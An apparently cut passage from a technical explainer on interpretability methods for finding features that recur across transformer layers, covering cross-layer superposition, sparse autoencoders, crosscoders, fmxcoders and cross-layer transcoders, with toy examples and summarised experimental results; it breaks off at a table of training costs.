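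A toy construction shows how far such a split can go. Suppose the stream contains 10,000 yes-or-no features, only a few of which are on at any time, and the model has to compute the logical AND of every pair. Researchers call a network that does this a universal AND gate. With one neuron per pair, it would need about 50 million neurons.

With superposition, 10,000 neurons are enough for an approximate answer. Each neuron reads a random tenth of the features, adds them up, subtracts 1 and applies ReLU, so its output is zero unless at least two of its features are on. About 100 neurons read both "Danish" and "coastal". When these two features are on, their average output is 1. When "Danish" and "royal" are on instead, only the ten or so neurons that also read "royal" output 1, so the average over all 100 is about 0.1. A later layer can use this average to distinguish the two cases, even though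 no neuron is dedicated to a single pair.

Now suppose the 10,000 neurons are scattered at random over the MLPs of 20 layers, with 500 in each. One part of the stream is reserved for the input features and a perpendicular part for the outputs. Because no MLP writes to the part the MLPs read from, a neuron receives the same input in layer 17 as it would in layer 2, leaving normalisation aside. The outputs add up in the stream, so the result after the last layer is exactly what a single layer with all 10,000 neurons would have produced.

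In this network, the 100 neurons that form the gate for "Danish and coastal" are spread across the layers, about five in each, so deleting a layer weakens the answer by about 5%. Halfway through the layers, the answer is half finished, and an SAE trained there might find fragments of many features that make little sense on their own. Someone who studied each MLP separately might list a weak "Danish and coastal" feature 20 times. Each version uses different neurons and makes different errors, so only the sum over all layers is reliable. For example, if two of the five neurons in one layer also happen to read "royal", that layer's false alarm for "Danish and royal" is 0.4 instead of 0.1.

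It is unclear whether real models do this. In an exploratory study, researchers examined SAE errors in Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google. An SAE's error is the part of an activation vector that the SAE fails to reconstruct. After a prompt such as "The girls that the assistants hate", the model had to choose a verb that agreed with "girls". In a circuit that earlier work had mapped for this task, errors in each layer fed mainly into errors in later layers, and eventually into a "plural subject" feature at layer 18. The researchers suspected that the errors contained partly formed versions of this feature, which an SAE at a single layer could not detect.

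To test this, they replaced the errors at the last word with their average values in all but the final two layers. On a scale where the intact model scores 1 and a model with the whole circuit averaged out scores 0, performance fell to 0.13. Restoring the "plural subject" feature alone did not repair all the damage, as it should have if the errors served only to build that feature. Restoring about 25 features around layers 18 and 19 brought the score back to roughly 0.75–0.85.

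This result is consistent with a group of features that several layers build together, but also with the less interesting possibility that the errors contain ordinary features the SAEs missed. The first explanation also fits poorly with the timing in the circuit. Attention moves the information about the subject to the last word only at layer 16, so errors at that word in earlier layers can hardly be partly built versions of "plural subject". The researchers had hoped to learn more with crosscoders but could not train them well enough. They treat cross-layer superposition as one hypothesis among several.

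Evidence that later layers depend on earlier ones, as in an amplification chain, would count against cross-layer superposition. If features are spread across layers because each layer has too few neurons, a wider model of the same depth should concentrate each feature in fewer layers.

### Small steps towards the answer

Jastrzębski, Arpit and colleagues (2017), in *Residual Connections Encourage Iterative Inference*, argue that networks with additive connections tend to refine one answer step by step. Let $R(h)$ be the loss the model would have if it stopped at state $h$ and applied its final output step immediately. Layer $l$ adds $F_l$ to the state, so $h_{l+1} = h_l + F_l$. The loss at the end is the loss at the start plus every change along the way:

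$$R(h_L) = R(h_0) + \sum_{l=0}^{L-1}\left[R(h_l + F_l) - R(h_l)\right] \approx R(h_0) + \sum_{l=0}^{L-1} F_l \cdot \nabla R(h_l)$$

The approximation holds if each update is small. The gradient $\nabla R(h_l)$ points in the direction that raises the loss fastest, so an update lowers the loss when its dot product with the gradient is negative. Training reduces the final loss, and it can do this by making every layer move the state in a direction that lowers the loss.

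If the state changes little between two layers, the direction that would most reduce the loss usually changes little too, so training pushes both layers to make nearly the same change to the state. Suppose a model is choosing between "Denmark" and "Croatia", and "Denmark" is correct. If both have equal scores, the loss is 0.69. If each of three layers then raises the score of "Denmark" by 1, the loss falls to 0.31, then 0.13, then 0.05. All three layers write in the same direction, though each reduces the loss by less than the one before. They may still rely on different evidence. For example, one might respond to the word "Copenhagen" and another to the pattern of an analogy in the prompt.

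Jastrzębski and colleagues tested their argument on image classifiers. In every block (the equivalent of a layer), the updates pointed against the gradient on average, most clearly in the later blocks. Those later blocks also made small changes, often correcting images that the network had narrowly misclassified at the block before. But in two of the four architectures, the first blocks changed the state by up to twice its own length. The approximation is poor for changes that large, and Jastrzębski and colleagues do not regard these early blocks as refining an existing answer.

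*Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* repeats the measurement on the language model Pythia 6.9B, using about 16 million tokens. In each of the model's 32 layers, the cosine between the update and the gradient was negative at least 95% of the time. Its magnitude never exceeded 0.05, but that is far more than chance would produce in a space with 8,388,608 dimensions. Virtually all of the model's cosines were below −0.0006, compared with only 5% in a sample of random vectors with the same number of dimensions.

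This is good evidence that layers tend to reduce the loss, but it describes only a small part of what they do. A cosine of 0.05 means that 0.25% of the update's squared length lies along the gradient. To first order, the rest of the update has no effect on the loss. Some of this mismatch is unavoidable, because the gradient depends on the actual next token, which the model doesn't have access to. Even so, most of a layer's update could serve other purposes, such as preparing intermediate results, while the update as a whole still slightly improves the prediction.

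The tuned lens also shows refinement. It is a set of linear maps, one for each layer, that Belrose and colleagues trained to turn the stream at that layer into the model's final prediction. The decoded predictions tend to improve smoothly from layer to layer. The logit lens often misses this progress, perhaps because earlier layers represent the same information differently from the last one. In GPT-Neo 2.7B, for instance, the logit lens produced no sensible predictions before layer 21, while the tuned lens did. This may partly explain why Lad and colleagues saw little progress with the logit lens in the first half of their models.

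Belrose and colleagues found that a map trained for one layer usually works at nearby layers with only a modest loss of accuracy. Neighbouring layers therefore seem to update much the same representation, although it changes more between distant layers. They also found that examples which take many training steps to learn tend to get their final classification in later layers, as one would expect if difficult examples need more refinement. Csordás and colleagues, who measured difficulty differently, found that models did not use late layers more on harder problems.

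The derivation does not show that every layer must lower the loss. Training acts on the final loss, so one layer may raise $R$ if this allows a later layer to lower it further. The derivation also assumes that the steps are small, so it does not explain why they are. In the example with Denmark, a single layer could have raised the score by 3. A layer might have too few neurons to do that, or some of the evidence might become available only in later layers.

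Evidence suggests that successive refinements usually differ from one another. If they all applied the same operation, a network should also work with a single shared block. Jastrzębski and colleagues found that simply sharing blocks made the activations explode and caused overfitting, though existing remedies helped somewhat. Looped language models have also had mixed results. If the decoded prediction stayed the same or got worse over a long stretch of layers, that would be evidence against refinement in that part of a model.

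### Facts needed at more than one depth

Some questions require a model to look up facts in a certain order. To complete "The currency of the country whose capital is Copenhagen is the", it has to get from Copenhagen to Denmark, then from Denmark to the krone. If the first lookup finishes at layer 10, a copy of the second at layer 5 runs too early to use the result, as in the Little Mermaid example. That copy could still complete "The currency of Denmark is the", where Denmark is available from the start. It would help with the longer question only if the model first wrote "Denmark" in its answer, because the new token would then pass through all the layers from the bottom.

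A model can answer a two-step question with one copy of each fact if it can do the lookups in the right order. For example, it could map capitals to countries at layer 10 and countries to currencies at layer 11. But different questions can need the same lookups in opposite orders. "The mother of Anna's husband" requires finding the husband first and then the mother, while "the husband of Anna's mother" requires the reverse. A model that stores all its facts about mothers in one layer and all its facts about husbands in another can answer only one of these questions in a single pass. To answer both, it needs a second copy of one set of facts.

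Such copies take up space, so a model that has room for $N$ lookups and keeps a fraction $f$ of its facts at two depths can store only $N/(1+f)$ different facts. If it stored every fact twice, it could hold only $N/2$. Training should therefore favour second copies mainly for facts that often appear in both positions, and only if the model frequently has to combine facts without writing out the intermediate answer.

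One-step recall puts no such pressure on a model. Ameisen and colleagues traced how their 18-layer model completes "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of" with "basketball". One path led from "plays" and "sport" to sports in general, and another from the name to basketball. Suppressing either path strongly affected the answer but had much less effect on the other path, so the two seem to run in parallel. A feature in layer 1 already responded to the name, so a lookup could start early. In the Copenhagen question, by contrast, the model can't look up the currency until it has found the country.

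If models regularly used copies of facts in late layers for later reasoning steps, those layers should matter more on questions with several steps. Csordás and colleagues found no such increase, which counts somewhat against the explanation, although they did not look for copies of particular facts.

Editing a fact would be a more direct test. A researcher could change the weights in the early layers so that the model names the euro when asked directly for Denmark's currency. If the model has a separate copy of the fact in its later layers, it should still answer "krone" to the question about Copenhagen. If both answers change, the model probably uses the same copy for both questions rather than repeating the lookup at another depth.

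### Duplicates and related operations

Whether these mechanisms produce true duplicates depends on the criterion for sameness. The table shows what to expect of two components in different layers under each mechanism.

| Reason for repetition | Same direction written? | Active on the same inputs? | Same function? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Renewing a fading signal | yes | yes, once the signal is present | yes between two amplifiers, but not between an amplifier and the layer that first wrote the signal |
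| Sharing work between layers | roughly | mostly | roughly, since each layer supplies a partial and noisy version |
| Refining the answer in small steps | partly | not necessarily | not necessarily |
| Storing a fact at two depths | yes, or nearly so | not necessarily, because the input may appear only at the later depth | yes |

Judged by function, the clearest duplicates are amplifiers of the same signal and facts stored at two depths. When layers share work, each performs part of one operation, and combining the parts describes it more accurately than any part alone. Combining two copies of a fact is riskier, as with the early and late lookups for Copenhagen. If layers refine an answer step by step, their operations should have related effects on the answer but may use different evidence.

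## Finding one feature in several layers

Separate SAEs for each layer list a persistent feature many times. In an example from Lindsey and colleagues, they list 13 features instead of three. To count these layer by layer, suppose the two original features are "Danish" and "coastal", both present from layer 1. The MLPs in layers 3 and 4 combine them into "Danish and coastal", and all three features are still in the residual stream at layer 5.

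| Layer | "Danish" | "coastal" | "Danish and coastal" | Features listed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | yes | no | 2 |
| 2 | yes | yes | no | 2 |
| 3 | yes | yes | yes | 3 |
| 4 | yes | yes | yes | 3 |
| 5 | yes | yes | yes | 3 |
| Total | 5 | 5 | 3 | 13 |

The graph of which feature causes which is cluttered too. Ten of its arrows show only that a feature persists into the next layer (four for "Danish", four for "coastal" and two for the combination). Another four show the actual computation, in which two layers each combine two inputs. With a single dictionary for all five layers, three features and two arrows would ideally be enough.

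### Matching features after training

One remedy is to keep the separate SAEs and work out afterwards which of their features correspond. Laptev, Balagansky and colleagues (2025), in *Analyze Feature Flow to Enhance Interpretation and Steering in Language Models*, do this by comparing decoder directions, which requires only the SAEs' weights and no text. If $d_i^A$ is the direction of feature $i$ in SAE $A$, scaled to length 1, its match in SAE $B$ is

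$$j = \arg\max_k \; d_i^A \cdot d_k^B$$

the feature whose direction has the highest cosine with it.

Laptev and colleagues also used this method to trace where a feature comes from. They compared each feature in the stream after a layer with features in the attention output, the MLP output and the stream before the layer. If only the earlier stream contains a close match, the feature has probably just persisted. If the MLP or attention output contains one as well, the layer has probably processed the feature, for instance by amplifying it. A match in the MLP or attention output alone suggests a new feature. This comparison helps to separate persistence from repeated writing, which SAEs on the stream alone cannot do.

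In Gemma 2 2B, which has 26 layers, the share of features that came from the earlier stream alone began to rise around layer 16. The share that came only from the MLP fell after layer 18, so the last layers seem to form fewer new features. Laptev and colleagues tested the matches by removing a feature's closest match and checking whether the feature switched off. It switched off much more often than when they removed one of the five closest matches at random, which suggests that the matches reflect causation as well as similarity.

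Matching features becomes less reliable as the layers get farther apart. In *Mechanistic Permutability*, Balagansky, Maksimov and Gavrilov (2024) paired the features of Gemma 2 SAEs one to one and asked another language model whether the two descriptions in each pair meant the same thing. Starting from layers 10, 12 and 20, they found that the similarity declined gradually and remained significant for about five layers.

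Features whose directions change from layer to layer would produce such a decline. Suppose a feature's direction has a cosine of 0.9 with its direction one layer earlier, and that each change is in a new direction. After ten layers, its cosine with the original direction is only $0.9^{10} \approx 0.35$, and some other, related feature may be closer. Laptev and colleagues therefore match only neighbouring layers and chain the results. But after one wrong link, the rest of the chain follows the wrong feature. If each link independently has a 90% chance of being right, a chain of ten is entirely right only about 35% of the time. Balagansky and colleagues found that chained matches were adequate for nearby layers but diverged from direct matches for layers further apart.

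Before layer 10, the judge rated almost no pairs as having the same meaning. Balagansky and colleagues attribute this mainly to differences in how many features the SAEs used per token. The average was 141 at layer 2, 59 at layer 3 and 125 at layer 4. When they chose SAEs with more similar averages, the matched features predicted the next layer's stream significantly better.

Random variation in training is a more basic difficulty. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained SAEs on the same data in the same order and changed only the random starting weights. They paired the features of two SAEs to maximize average similarity, once by encoder and once by decoder. A feature counted as shared if both pairings gave it the same partner, each with a cosine of at least 0.7. Two SAEs for an MLP in Pythia 160M shared 42% of their features,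 and two for an MLP in Llama 3 8B, with a dictionary four times as large, shared 30%. Even when they compared one Pythia SAE with eight others, about 35% of its features had no counterpart in any of them. Many of these unmatched features were easy to interpret, so they were not simply noise.

A missing match is therefore weak evidence that the model changed the feature, and successful matches also need careful interpretation. The Gemma SAEs that Balagansky and colleagues used all started from the same random seed, and Paulo and Belrose think the good results probably depend on that shared seed. Laptev and colleagues used the same collection of SAEs for their main experiments.

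Features also need not correspond one to one. *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?* (Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues, 2026) compares several SAEs trained at the same place in a tiny story-writing model. Two features from different SAEs both responded most strongly to "mom", "dad" and "my". The researchers distributed each feature's activity over the features of the other SAE, favouring pairs that were active on the same tokens. On stories about families, nearly 99% of the first feature's activity went to the second, but this accounted for only 55% of the second feature's activity, a difference that a one-to-one match would hide.

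They also prove that, even for SAEs at the same place in the model, two features can have identical directions and never be active together, or perpendicular directions and always be active together. A search by direction would never pair the perpendicular features.

### One dictionary for all layers

Researchers can avoid matching features across layers by training a single dictionary on all layers, as Yun and colleagues did in *Transformer visualization via dictionary learning* (2021). In *Residual Stream Analysis with Multi-Layer SAEs* (2024), Lawson and colleagues similarly trained a single SAE that is applied separately to each layer's residual stream. It reconstructed the stream about as well as single-layer SAEs. In both designs, a feature has one fixed direction but a separate activation at each layer.

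Such a dictionary needs several features for one concept if the concept's direction changes with depth. Lawson and colleagues tried to correct for this by first converting each layer's stream with a tuned lens. To their surprise, this did not obviously make features active at more layers. A tuned lens applies the same linear map to everything at a layer, so it may not help if each feature changes direction in its own way.

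A crosscoder reverses the arrangement: each feature has one activation for all layers but a separate direction at each. For a given token, let $a^l$ be the stream at layer $l$. The crosscoder multiplies each layer's vector by that layer's own encoder matrix, adds up the results and applies ReLU:

$$f = \text{ReLU}\left(\sum_{l} W_{enc}^{\,l}\, a^{l} + b_{enc}\right)$$

The vector $f$ contains a single activation for each feature. Each layer then has its own decoder, which rebuilds the stream at that layer from these shared activations:

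$$\hat a^{\,l} = W_{dec}^{\,l}\, f + b_{dec}^{\,l}$$

Training minimises the loss

$$\sum_{l} \|a^{l} - \hat a^{\,l}\|^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i \sum_l \|W_{dec,i}^{\,l}\|$$

The first term is the reconstruction error, summed over layers. The second is the sparsity penalty, which multiplies each feature's activation $f_i$ by the total length of its decoder vectors. The coefficient $\lambda$ sets the penalty's weight. If the penalty left out these lengths, training could reduce it without making the activations sparser, by shrinking the activations and enlarging the decoder vectors.

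In the earlier example, the "Copenhagen" direction $c$ has strengths of 1.5, 3 and 4.5 after three layers. One crosscoder feature can rebuild all three with an activation of 1 and decoder vectors of those lengths. Its penalty, before multiplying by the weight $\lambda$, is $1.5 + 3 + 4.5 = 9$. Three separate SAE features with decoder vectors of length 1 and activations of 1.5, 3 and 4.5 also have a total penalty of 9. So the penalty doesn't favour merging, but merging does save space in the dictionary, because the merged feature takes up one place instead of three.

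If the penalty used the length of the three decoder vectors joined into one, the merged feature's penalty would be only $\sqrt{1.5^2 + 3^2 + 4.5^2} \approx 5.6$, and training would favour merging directly. Lindsey and colleagues preferred the sum of lengths because it makes the loss directly comparable with those of separate SAEs and is better suited to finding features that belong to particular layers.

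A crosscoder groups by shared activity, while Yun and colleagues' dictionary groups by shared direction, so each has trouble with cases that the other handles easily. In a prompt that names Copenhagen, $c$ may be in the stream from layer 1, but in the prompt about the city with the Little Mermaid statue, it may appear only at layer 10. A dictionary with fixed directions can represent both cases with one feature that is active at different layers. A crosscoder would need separate features for the early and the late "Copenhagen", because a crosscoder feature cannot be active at layer 10 and inactive at layer 1 on the same token.

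If the direction for "Copenhagen" instead changes from layer to layer, a crosscoder needs only one feature, while a dictionary with fixed directions needs several. But a crosscoder can also wrongly merge features that compute different things on the same tokens, such as the Denmark lookup and the capital marker in the earlier toy model.

### Experiments on an 18-layer model

Lindsey and colleagues trained a crosscoder on the residual stream at all layers of an 18-layer model and compared it with 18 SAEs, one per layer. A crosscoder with $F$ features takes as much compute to train as 18 SAEs with $F$ features each, because each of its features has encoder and decoder weights at every layer. It can therefore be as compute-efficient as the SAEs only if merging features that recur across layers greatly reduces the total number needed.

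For the same total number of features, the crosscoder had a substantially lower loss than the SAEs, but at large budgets it needed about twice as much training compute to reach the same loss. Lindsey and colleagues also counted the features active across the whole model at a given reconstruction error, and the crosscoder had far fewer. Part of that advantage comes from the counting method, since a feature present throughout the model counts 18 times in the SAEs and once in the crosscoder.

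Merging saves just as many features when one layer writes a signal and the others leave it unchanged, so these results don't show that several layers perform the same computation.

The length of a feature's decoder vector at each layer shows how strongly the feature contributes there. In a random sample of 50 features, most peaked at one layer and weakened on either side. The decline was sometimes abrupt but more often gradual, and many features kept considerable strength at most or all layers. No particular span of layers stood out. When Lindsey and colleagues restricted each feature to a window of neighbouring layers, the loss changed roughly in proportion as the window grew from one layer to all 18.

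Lindsey and colleagues leave open whether such a gradual rise comes from joint computation or from amplification. They think settling this would take further work, ideally an analysis of the circuits involved.

Feature directions also changed across layers, which Lindsey and colleagues call feature drift. Some features kept a fairly stable direction wherever they were strong, while others changed direction at about the same rate as they faded. A few persisted through the whole model while their direction changed rapidly. Most directions were still much more stable than chance would predict, but drift is a problem for any method that matches features by direction.

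A feature's direction can change between layers because a layer adds something to the stream, even if nothing is removed. Suppose the stream contains $c$, and the next layer adds $0.5k$ on the same tokens, where $k$ is perpendicular to $c$ and has the same length. The sum $c + 0.5k$ has a cosine of 0.89 with $c$. If $k$ represents "is a capital", the feature drifts because the model is adding facts about Copenhagen.

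Lindsey and colleagues found signs of another mechanism in a crosscoder that read an MLP's input and rebuilt both that input and the MLP's output. Its features fell into three clear groups, which helped rebuild only the input, only the output, or both. In the last group, the input and output directions were positively correlated on average, but only weakly. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that MLPs pass on many features without any nonlinear change, but in a different direction. This counts as repeating a signal if features are matched by activity, but not if they are matched by direction.

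### How many layers a crosscoder feature depends on

Barez and colleagues describe crosscoders as a way to remove the duplicate features that complicate circuit analysis. A 2026 result casts doubt on how well standard crosscoders combine information from different layers. Decoder lengths show where a feature contributes to the reconstruction, but not which layers determine its activation. Demou, Koromilas and colleagues (2026), in *fmxcoders*, measured this by setting the crosscoder's input from one layer to zero and leaving the other layers intact. For feature $i$ and layer $l$, they computed the average relative change in activation,

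$$S_i^{\,l} = \mathbb{E}_x\left[\left|\frac{z_i(x) - z_i(M_l(x))}{z_i(x) + \epsilon}\right|\right]$$

where $z_i(x)$ is the feature's activation on input $x$, $M_l(x)$ is the same input without layer $l$, and $\epsilon$ is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. The feature's functional coherence is

$$c_i^{\,f} = \frac{\sum_l S_i^{\,l}}{\max_l S_i^{\,l}}$$

Suppose a crosscoder covers eight layers. Removing one of them lowers a feature's activation by 80%, removing any one of four others lowers it by 20%, and removing any of the remaining three has no effect. The functional coherence is then $(0.8 + 4 \times 0.2)/0.8 = 2$. The score is 1 for a feature that depends on a single layer and 8 for one that depends equally on all eight. Demou and colleagues also computed a norm coherence, which uses the lengths of the decoder vectors in place of $S_i^{\,l}$.

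Because $\epsilon$ is only $10^{-8}$, a token on which the feature is active only when a layer is missing would produce an enormous value and could dominate the average. Anyone reusing the measure would be safer including only tokens on which the feature is active with every layer present.

Demou and colleagues trained crosscoders with 16,384 features on eight middle layers of four models. In Pythia-410M, the features contributed to the reconstruction at nearly all eight layers (average norm coherence above 7), but their activations effectively depended on only one or two (average functional coherence of about 2).

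The researchers attribute this to two properties of the standard design. Nothing links a feature's weights at one layer to its weights at another, and the loss does not penalise a feature for relying on a single layer. Their alternative, the factorized masked crosscoder (fmxcoder), changes both.

A standard encoder has a separate weight for every combination of stream dimension $j$, feature $i$ and layer $l$. In the simpler of two factorized versions, each weight is a sum of products:

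$$E_{j,i,l} = \sum_{r=1}^{R} W_{jr}\, U_{ir}\, V_{lr}$$

Here $W$ depends only on the dimension, $U$ only on the feature and $V$ only on the layer. All features therefore share the same $R$ patterns across layers, and each combines them in its own proportions. The main version replaces the three numbers in each product with small matrices, so that one layer pattern can affect features differently. The decoder has the same structure.

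This restricts the weights less than it may seem, because Demou and colleagues gave the fmxcoder about as many parameters as the standard crosscoder. In GPT-2 Small, each feature's matrix has $244 \times 25 = 6{,}100$ entries, compared with $768 \times 8 = 6{,}144$ encoder weights per feature in the standard crosscoder. The benefit may therefore come mostly from sharing, since a training update to a shared factor changes the weights of many features and layers at once.

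The second change is masking, which gives each layer's input a 5% chance of being set to zero for any given token during training. The crosscoder must still rebuild all eight layers. At least one layer is missing for about a third of tokens ($1 - 0.95^8 \approx 0.34$). A feature that reads from one layer fails whenever that layer is missing, while a feature that reads equally from all eight loses only an eighth of its input when one is missing.

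Factorization and masking together roughly doubled average functional coherence in Pythia-410M, to about 4, but neither had much effect alone. The improvement is unsurprising, because masking trains features to withstand the loss of a layer and functional coherence measures how well they do so.

Demou and colleagues therefore also tested how useful the features were for six classification tasks, such as identifying a news story's topic or a product review's sentiment. For each task, they chose the single feature that best separated the classes. The table gives the average F1, a score that combines precision and recall, with a maximum of 100.

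| Model | Per-layer SAE | Standard crosscoder | fmxcoder without masking | fmxcoder with 5% masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 65.7 | 67.6 | 78.3 | 73.5 |
| Pythia-410M | 65.0 | 47.4 | 74.3 | 68.1 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 64.6 | 47.0 | 78.4 | 71.2 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 64.8 | 51.2 | 81.9 | 73.0 |

The standard crosscoder did much worse than the SAEs on three of the four models and slightly better on GPT-2 Small. Both fmxcoders beat the SAEs on every model, and the unmasked version was always the best. But in Pythia-410M, the unmasked fmxcoder's features had a functional coherence of only about 2, the same as the standard crosscoder's. Greater reliance on several layers therefore cannot explain its 27-point gain.

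The fmxcoders also reconstructed the stream better than the standard crosscoder. With masking, they reduced the mean squared error from 0.64 to 0.33 in GPT-2 Small, from 0.05 to 0.03 in Pythia-410M, from 0.31 to 0.23 in Pythia-1.4B and from 3.29 to 2.07 in Gemma 2 2B. The SAEs were still clearly more accurate in Gemma, with an error of 1.58.

Some evidence suggests that features tied to meaning have higher functional coherence. In the masked fmxcoder for Gemma 2 2B, a feature for US states and cities had a functional coherence of 6.9, and one for negative words such as "regret" and "despise" had 7.0. Features for digits and for closing brackets scored 1.0. Norm coherence differed much less, at 6.7 for the states and cities feature and 5.8 for the digits feature.

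To test this on more features, Demou and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini judge whether each feature represented a concept or a surface pattern. With the masked fmxcoder, the number of concept features rose from 160 to 2,045 in GPT-2 Small, from 128 to 1,324 in Pythia-410M, from 399 to 1,195 in Pythia-1.4B and from 405 to 3,319 in Gemma 2 2B. Surface features still outnumbered them in every model, by more than seven to one in Pythia-1.4B. Demou and colleagues warn that such a judge is not always reliable. Their main results also come from one training run per model and variant, a significant limitation because SAEs vary so much with the random seed.

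A feature with low functional coherence may still be present in many layers. For example, if layer 1 writes "Copenhagen" and the signal persists unchanged through every later layer, a crosscoder can detect it at any one layer and rebuild it at all the others, which gives a functional coherence of 1. It is also unclear whether the result extends to the crosscoder of Lindsey and colleagues, which covered all 18 layers of its model and used a sparsity penalty. Demou and colleagues instead limited the number of active features to an average of 64 per token.

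Both groups trained their crosscoders on the residual stream, where information carried forward from an earlier layer can look like repeated computation. Predicting MLP outputs instead would reduce this problem. Lindsey and colleagues ran preliminary experiments of this kind, using features computed from the residual stream at one layer to predict the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones.

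## How a cross-layer transcoder works

A cross-layer transcoder (CLT) predicts MLP outputs, like a per-layer transcoder (PLT), but a single feature can have decoders for several layers, as in a crosscoder. Each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and writes only to the MLP outputs of that layer and later ones. Ameisen and colleagues developed the design at Anthropic and published results for two models in March 2025.

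### From the stream to the MLP outputs

A CLT for a model with $L$ layers has $L$ groups of $N$ features, one group per layer. For one token, let $x^{\ell}$ be the residual stream at layer $\ell$. The activations of that layer's features are

$$z^{\ell} = \text{JumpReLU}\left(W_{enc}^{\,\ell}\,x^{\ell}\right)$$

where each row of $W_{enc}^{\,\ell}$ is the encoder of one feature. JumpReLU compares each resulting number with a threshold that the feature has learned. It sets the number to zero if it falls short of the threshold and otherwise leaves it unchanged. With a threshold of 0.5, an input of 0.4 becomes 0 and an input of 0.8 stays 0.8. An ordinary ReLU with a bias of −0.5 would also remove the weak input, but it would shrink the strong one to 0.3.

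Let $y^{\ell}$ be the output of the model's own MLP at layer $\ell$. The CLT predicts it by adding up contributions from the features of that layer and all earlier ones:

$$\hat y^{\,\ell} = \sum_{j=1}^{\ell} W_{dec}^{\,j\to\ell}\,z^{j}$$

The matrix $W_{dec}^{\,j\to\ell}$ contains the decoders through which features at layer $j$ write to the MLP output at layer $\ell$. A feature at layer 1 has a decoder for every layer, while a feature at the last layer has only one.

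All layers train together, because a feature at layer 1 affects the error at every later layer. The loss is

$$\sum_{\ell=1}^{L}\|\hat y^{\,\ell} - y^{\ell}\|^2 + \lambda\sum_{\ell=1}^{L}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\tanh\left(\kappa\,\|W_{dec,i}^{\,\ell}\|\,z_i^{\ell}\right)$$

The first term is the squared error of the predictions, and the second is the sparsity penalty. In the penalty, $z_i^{\ell}$ is the activation of feature $i$ at layer $\ell$, and $W_{dec,i}^{\,\ell}$ is the vector made by joining all the feature's decoders end to end. The function tanh starts at 0 and levels off at 1, so every clearly active feature adds about 1 to the sum however strong it is, and the sum roughly counts the active features. The constant $\kappa$ sets how soon the function levels off, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of the penalty.

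The joined length, which Lindsey and colleagues avoided in their crosscoder, favours merging features across layers.

### Three features become one

The earlier amplification chain is an example of what a CLT can merge. In that chain, layer 1 writes $2c$ for "Copenhagen", and layers 2 and 3 each add half as much again. Suppose layer 1 writes this signal because it reads a unit vector $e$, which the word's embedding contains at strength 1. The table shows how each kind of transcoder can describe the chain.

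| Layer | MLP output | PLTs | CLT |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $2c$ | Feature that reads $e$: activation 1, decoder $2c$ | Feature that reads $e$: activation 1, decoder $2c$ |
| 2 | $c$ | Feature that reads $c$: activation 2, decoder $0.5c$ | Same feature, decoder $c$ |
| 3 | $1.5c$ | Feature that reads $c$: activation 3, decoder $0.5c$ | Same feature, decoder $1.5c$ |

Both descriptions predict every MLP output exactly. They also agree if $e$ is twice as strong, since the chain then writes $4c$, $2c$ and $3c$, and the CLT feature predicts the same outputs with an activation of 2.

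The CLT needs one active feature instead of three. With $\kappa = 1$, its sparsity penalty before weighting is 0.99 instead of 2.63, so training favours the merged version.

The merged feature has fewer weights than the three separate features, since it has one encoder and three decoders, four vectors in all, while they have six. But a CLT gives every feature a decoder for its own layer and every later one, whether the feature needs them or not. With one feature per layer, a three-layer CLT has $3+2+1=6$ decoders, twice as many as the PLTs. In a model with $L$ layers and the same number of features in each, a CLT has on average $(L+1)/2$ decoders per feature.

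The merged feature looks much the same if the three layers work in parallel. Suppose each layer reads $e$ and adds $1.5c$, as in cross-layer superposition. The CLT again needs one feature at layer 1, with three decoders each equal to $1.5c$. The CLT's weights therefore don't show whether layers 2 and 3 depend on layer 1.

A CLT feature can merge repeated computation only if the signal is present at the layer the feature reads from. If "Copenhagen" first appears at layer 10, as in the Little Mermaid example, the CLT needs another feature at a higher layer to predict any later amplification.

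A cross-layer feature is also harder to insert into the original model. Suppose someone adds the merged feature's three outputs to the stream on a text that doesn't mention Copenhagen. After layer 1 the strength is 2. In layer 2, the MLP responds to this signal by adding 1, and the inserted output adds another 1, which makes 4 instead of 3. In layer 3, the MLP adds 2 and the inserted output adds 1.5, which makes 7.5 instead of 4.5. Ameisen and colleagues avoid this double counting by computing the altered MLP outputs once, holding them fixed up to a chosen layer, and letting the model run freely after it.

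### Anthropic's results in 2025

Ameisen and colleagues trained CLTs of several sizes on an 18-layer research model and on Claude 3.5 Haiku, then one of Anthropic's commercial models. The table describes the largest CLT for each model.

| | 18-layer model | Claude 3.5 Haiku |
|---|---|---|
| Features | 10 million | 30 million |
| Training tokens | about 3 billion | about 16 billion |
| Normalised reconstruction error | about 11.5% | 21.7% |
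| Active features per token (L0) | 88 | 235 |

The research model has no MLP in its first layer, so its CLT covers 17 layers. It uses about five active features in each. Larger CLTs had lower errors in both models. In Haiku, the number of active features also fell, because the researchers raised the sparsity penalty as the CLTs grew.

A CLT with a low average error may still be a poor substitute for the MLPs. To test this, the researchers ran the replacement model, in which the CLT's predictions replace all MLP outputs while attention works as usual. The CLT was trained only on streams from the original model, but here it reads a stream that contains its own errors from earlier layers, and these errors can compound. With the largest CLT for the research model, the replacement model's most likely next token matched the original's on 50% of the test prompts.

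The test prompts were random passages from the Pile, a public collection of text, excluding its books. Ameisen and colleagues kept only prompts on which the original model predicted the next token correctly but with less than 80% confidence, to filter out trivial cases. Excluding the more confident predictions probably made the test harder, since a small error can more easily change a less confident prediction. Excluding the incorrect ones may have made it easier, because the model often gives several tokens similar probabilities in those cases. The 50% therefore doesn't estimate agreement on ordinary text.

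CLTs scored higher on this test than PLTs with the same total number of features. Both did much better than a simpler alternative, which uses the model's own neurons and sets weak activations to zero.

Shabalin and Piotrowski got better results from neurons. In Gemma 3 4B, they kept only the most active neurons in each layer and trained a linear map to correct the resulting output. The model's predictions stayed closer to the original's than they did with transcoders, even though the MLP outputs were less accurate. The comparison somewhat favours the neurons, because they trained the linear map partly to preserve the model's predictions, while transcoders usually learn only to reproduce MLP outputs. They also used per-layer transcoders, so the result doesn't show how neurons compare with a CLT.

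### What a CLT costs

Ameisen and colleagues estimated how many hours it would take to train CLTs for two Gemma 2 models on a single H100, an Nvidia chip widely used to train AI models, running at half its peak speed.

| Model | Features | Training tokens | Arithmetic operations | H100 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
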